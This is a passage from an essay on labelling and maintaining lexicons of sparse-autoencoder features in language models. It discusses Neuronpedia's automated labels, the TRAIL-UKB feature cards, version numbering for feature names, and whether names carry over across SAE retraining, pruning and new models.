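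However, a cheap labeller can consistently produce unhelpful labels for material its instructions don't suit. When Neuronpedia added a model trained only on Python code, the existing methods produced labels like "snippets of code", and its staff had to write new instructions for Python. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a Neuronpedia blog post, Lin and Chanin (2026) call many of the settings "vibes-based", including the prompt's wording and the choice of data to show the model. They also tried giving a feature's direction to the verbalizer from a natural language autoencoder, which is cheaper to run than a frontier model. It produced passable labels for some features, but they don't know why.

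It would be sensible to have language models draft descriptions, search for exceptions and apply each definition to thousands of texts. People would still have to take the final test, because showing that a language model can use a name correctly doesn't show that human readers understand it.

### Where the comparison with tasting breaks down

Food panelists have similar bodies and taste the sample itself. Their vocabulary describes what trained people perceive, so it doesn't need a term for a quality that no panelist can detect. But a model feature can respond to something that no reader notices, even with training. We therefore can't infer much from the success of food lexicons about features that people can't learn to recognize.

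Labellers also depend on whoever chose their texts, and even well-chosen texts may not show what a feature does. EleutherAI describes a Pythia feature that was active on function words and punctuation. The labelling model found no pattern in the texts, but the tokens the feature promoted most included "her", "she" and "herself". Anyone who saw only those texts would probably have called the feature meaningless.

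But labellers, unlike tasters, can measure a feature's activity exactly and change the sample as they like. Liu and colleagues' agent can test every token in a model's vocabulary by inserting each one into a short template, such as "The" followed by the token, and recording which ones activate the feature. On 100 features, descriptions that started from this method scored 88.5% after revision, compared with 91.4% for those that started from Neuronpedia's stored examples. The method sometimes found activating words that the stored examples lacked.

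The comparison with food therefore works better for training and testing than for perception, and labellers might even learn faster than tasters do. But a labeller may know exactly how active the feature is on each of a million texts and still have no idea what the texts that activate it have in common.

### What public registries record

Neuronpedia is the largest public registry, with more than 50 million searchable features and other directions. Its identifiers combine the model, the SAE and the feature number. According to Neuronpedia's guide *SAE Features*, visitors can test a feature on their own text, add or vote on labels, and leave comments.

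The page for feature 12494 in a dictionary for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B gives the SAE's type and training data, how often the feature is active (0.094%), the tokens it promotes and suppresses most, and the method and language model behind each label. The three labels are "specific references to historical figures or events", "Code, database, or technical terms" and "roles and treatment contexts". None has a score and nobody has commented, so a reader can't tell from the page which label to use, if any.

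Feature 2878 in the same dictionary also has three different unscored labels, though all of them concern code, numbers or formatting. These two pages aren't a random sample, so they don't show how common such disagreements are. Even when labels have scores, the scores may not help tell similar features apart. One of the site's methods averages the success rates on activating and non-activating texts, but the calculation doesn't require the two kinds of text to resemble each other.

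The closest thing to a full lexicon entry is a feature card in *TRAIL-UKB* (Antal, Csutora and colleagues, 2026), which catalogues 7,712 features of a model trained on the diagnosis histories of 502,383 people in the UK Biobank, a large health study. Each card describes which diagnoses activate the feature, what else tends to be in those patients' records, and how the feature affects the model's predictions. It also contains a logical rule for predicting when the feature is active, and a language model's description with a confidence rating. The language model wrote its description without access to the rule, so Antal and colleagues could compare the two.

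The cards also correct for a common mistake. A feature active on acid reflux may seem to concern gastritis as well, simply because many people with reflux have gastritis. Antal and colleagues therefore calculate how often each circumstance $b$ should appear, given the diagnoses that activate the feature:

$$Q(b) = \sum_t \pi_t\, B_t(b)$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on diagnosis $t$, and $B_t(b)$ is how often $b$ normally accompanies that diagnosis. Suppose $b$ is gastritis, and 70% of the activity falls on reflux, which gastritis accompanies 20% of the time, while 30% falls on ulcers, which it accompanies 50% of the time. The expected rate is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 29%. If gastritis appears in 29% of the feature's examples, the feature has no special connection with it, but a rate of 60% would suggest one. Labellers of text features could use the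 same check, because a feature for the word "bridge" will have many examples about rivers whether or not it responds to rivers.

As described, the cards don't include an agreed name or a measure of agreement between human readers. Antal and colleagues also released cards only for selected features, after screening them for privacy. Any lexicon for a model trained on private records will have this problem, because its best reference examples may be too private to publish.

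### Keeping a lexicon up to date

Registries already change their labels. Neuronpedia's *fall update* announced new labels for many Gemma features, written with a newer method. Older labels can remain beside newer ones, as on the page for feature 12494, so a paper that quotes "the Neuronpedia label" should also state which method and model produced it. The page for feature 4096 in the same dictionary has two labels about code and a third that reads "nothing, as it did not activate for any content". The third label describes a failed labelling attempt, but it isn't marked as withdrawn.

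A lexicon could avoid this confusion with two kinds of version number. Clearer wording or an extra reference would change dorvel 1.0 to 1.1. A change in which texts count, such as a decision to include restated prices, would change it to 2.0, and the word would keep its earlier meaning in papers that used version 1. If the name turned out to be wrong, the lexicon would keep the entry but mark it as withdrawn, with the date, the reason and a pointer to any replacement. Nobody should reuse the word for another feature, because readers would then misunderstand it in older papers.

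When a new SAE is trained on the same model, the name may no longer apply. In a closely related test on two image models, Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, removed a feature, separately removed its best match from another SAE training run, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. Too few features had names in the available annotations for Li to determine whether matched features kept their names.

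A cheaper test compares what the two features add at the layer where they were found. Its error is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the cosine between the two directions, $\rho$ measures how closely their activity matches across tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. Li counts an error of 0.25 or less as a pass, and this predicted the result of the full test wrongly for at most 1.3% of pairs in the first comparison. Even if the features are active on exactly the same tokens, the error can't fall below $1 - c^2$. At a cosine of 0.7, the usual standard for a match, that minimum is 0.51, so the pair is bound to fail. A pass requires a cosine of at least 0.87. If the same holds for text, a match at 0.7 is enough to suggest that a feature recurs but not to carry over the part of its entry about output. The invented feature's lowest cosine of 0.94 would allow a pass, provided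 that the activity also matched closely.

Small changes to the model itself may leave most of an entry usable. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) describes what happens when engineers remove half of a model's weights so that it needs less compute to run. An SAE trained on the original Gemma 3 1B left 1.1% of the variance in the model's activations unexplained. The figure rose to 2.4% after one method of pruning and to 7.7% after a cruder method. The cruder method also reduced the average number of active features from 11.4 to 4.5. A low reconstruction error doesn't show that each feature still responds to the same texts, so the maintainers should rerun the reference set and remeasure the activation strengths.

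An entirely new model needs a new search. Neuronpedia lists separate dictionaries for Gemma 2, 3 and 4, and feature 4117 in one has no connection with feature 4117 in another. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, developed a quick way to find the features for a known concept in an image generator. The method ranks features by how much more active they are on the concept than on other things, then looks for the smallest group that identifies it almost as well as the full dictionary does. It requires a concept that someone can already identify. Once "dorvel" has a reference set, its activating texts and near misses could provide that starting point in a language model. If the search returned three features, the new entry could keep the name and list all three.
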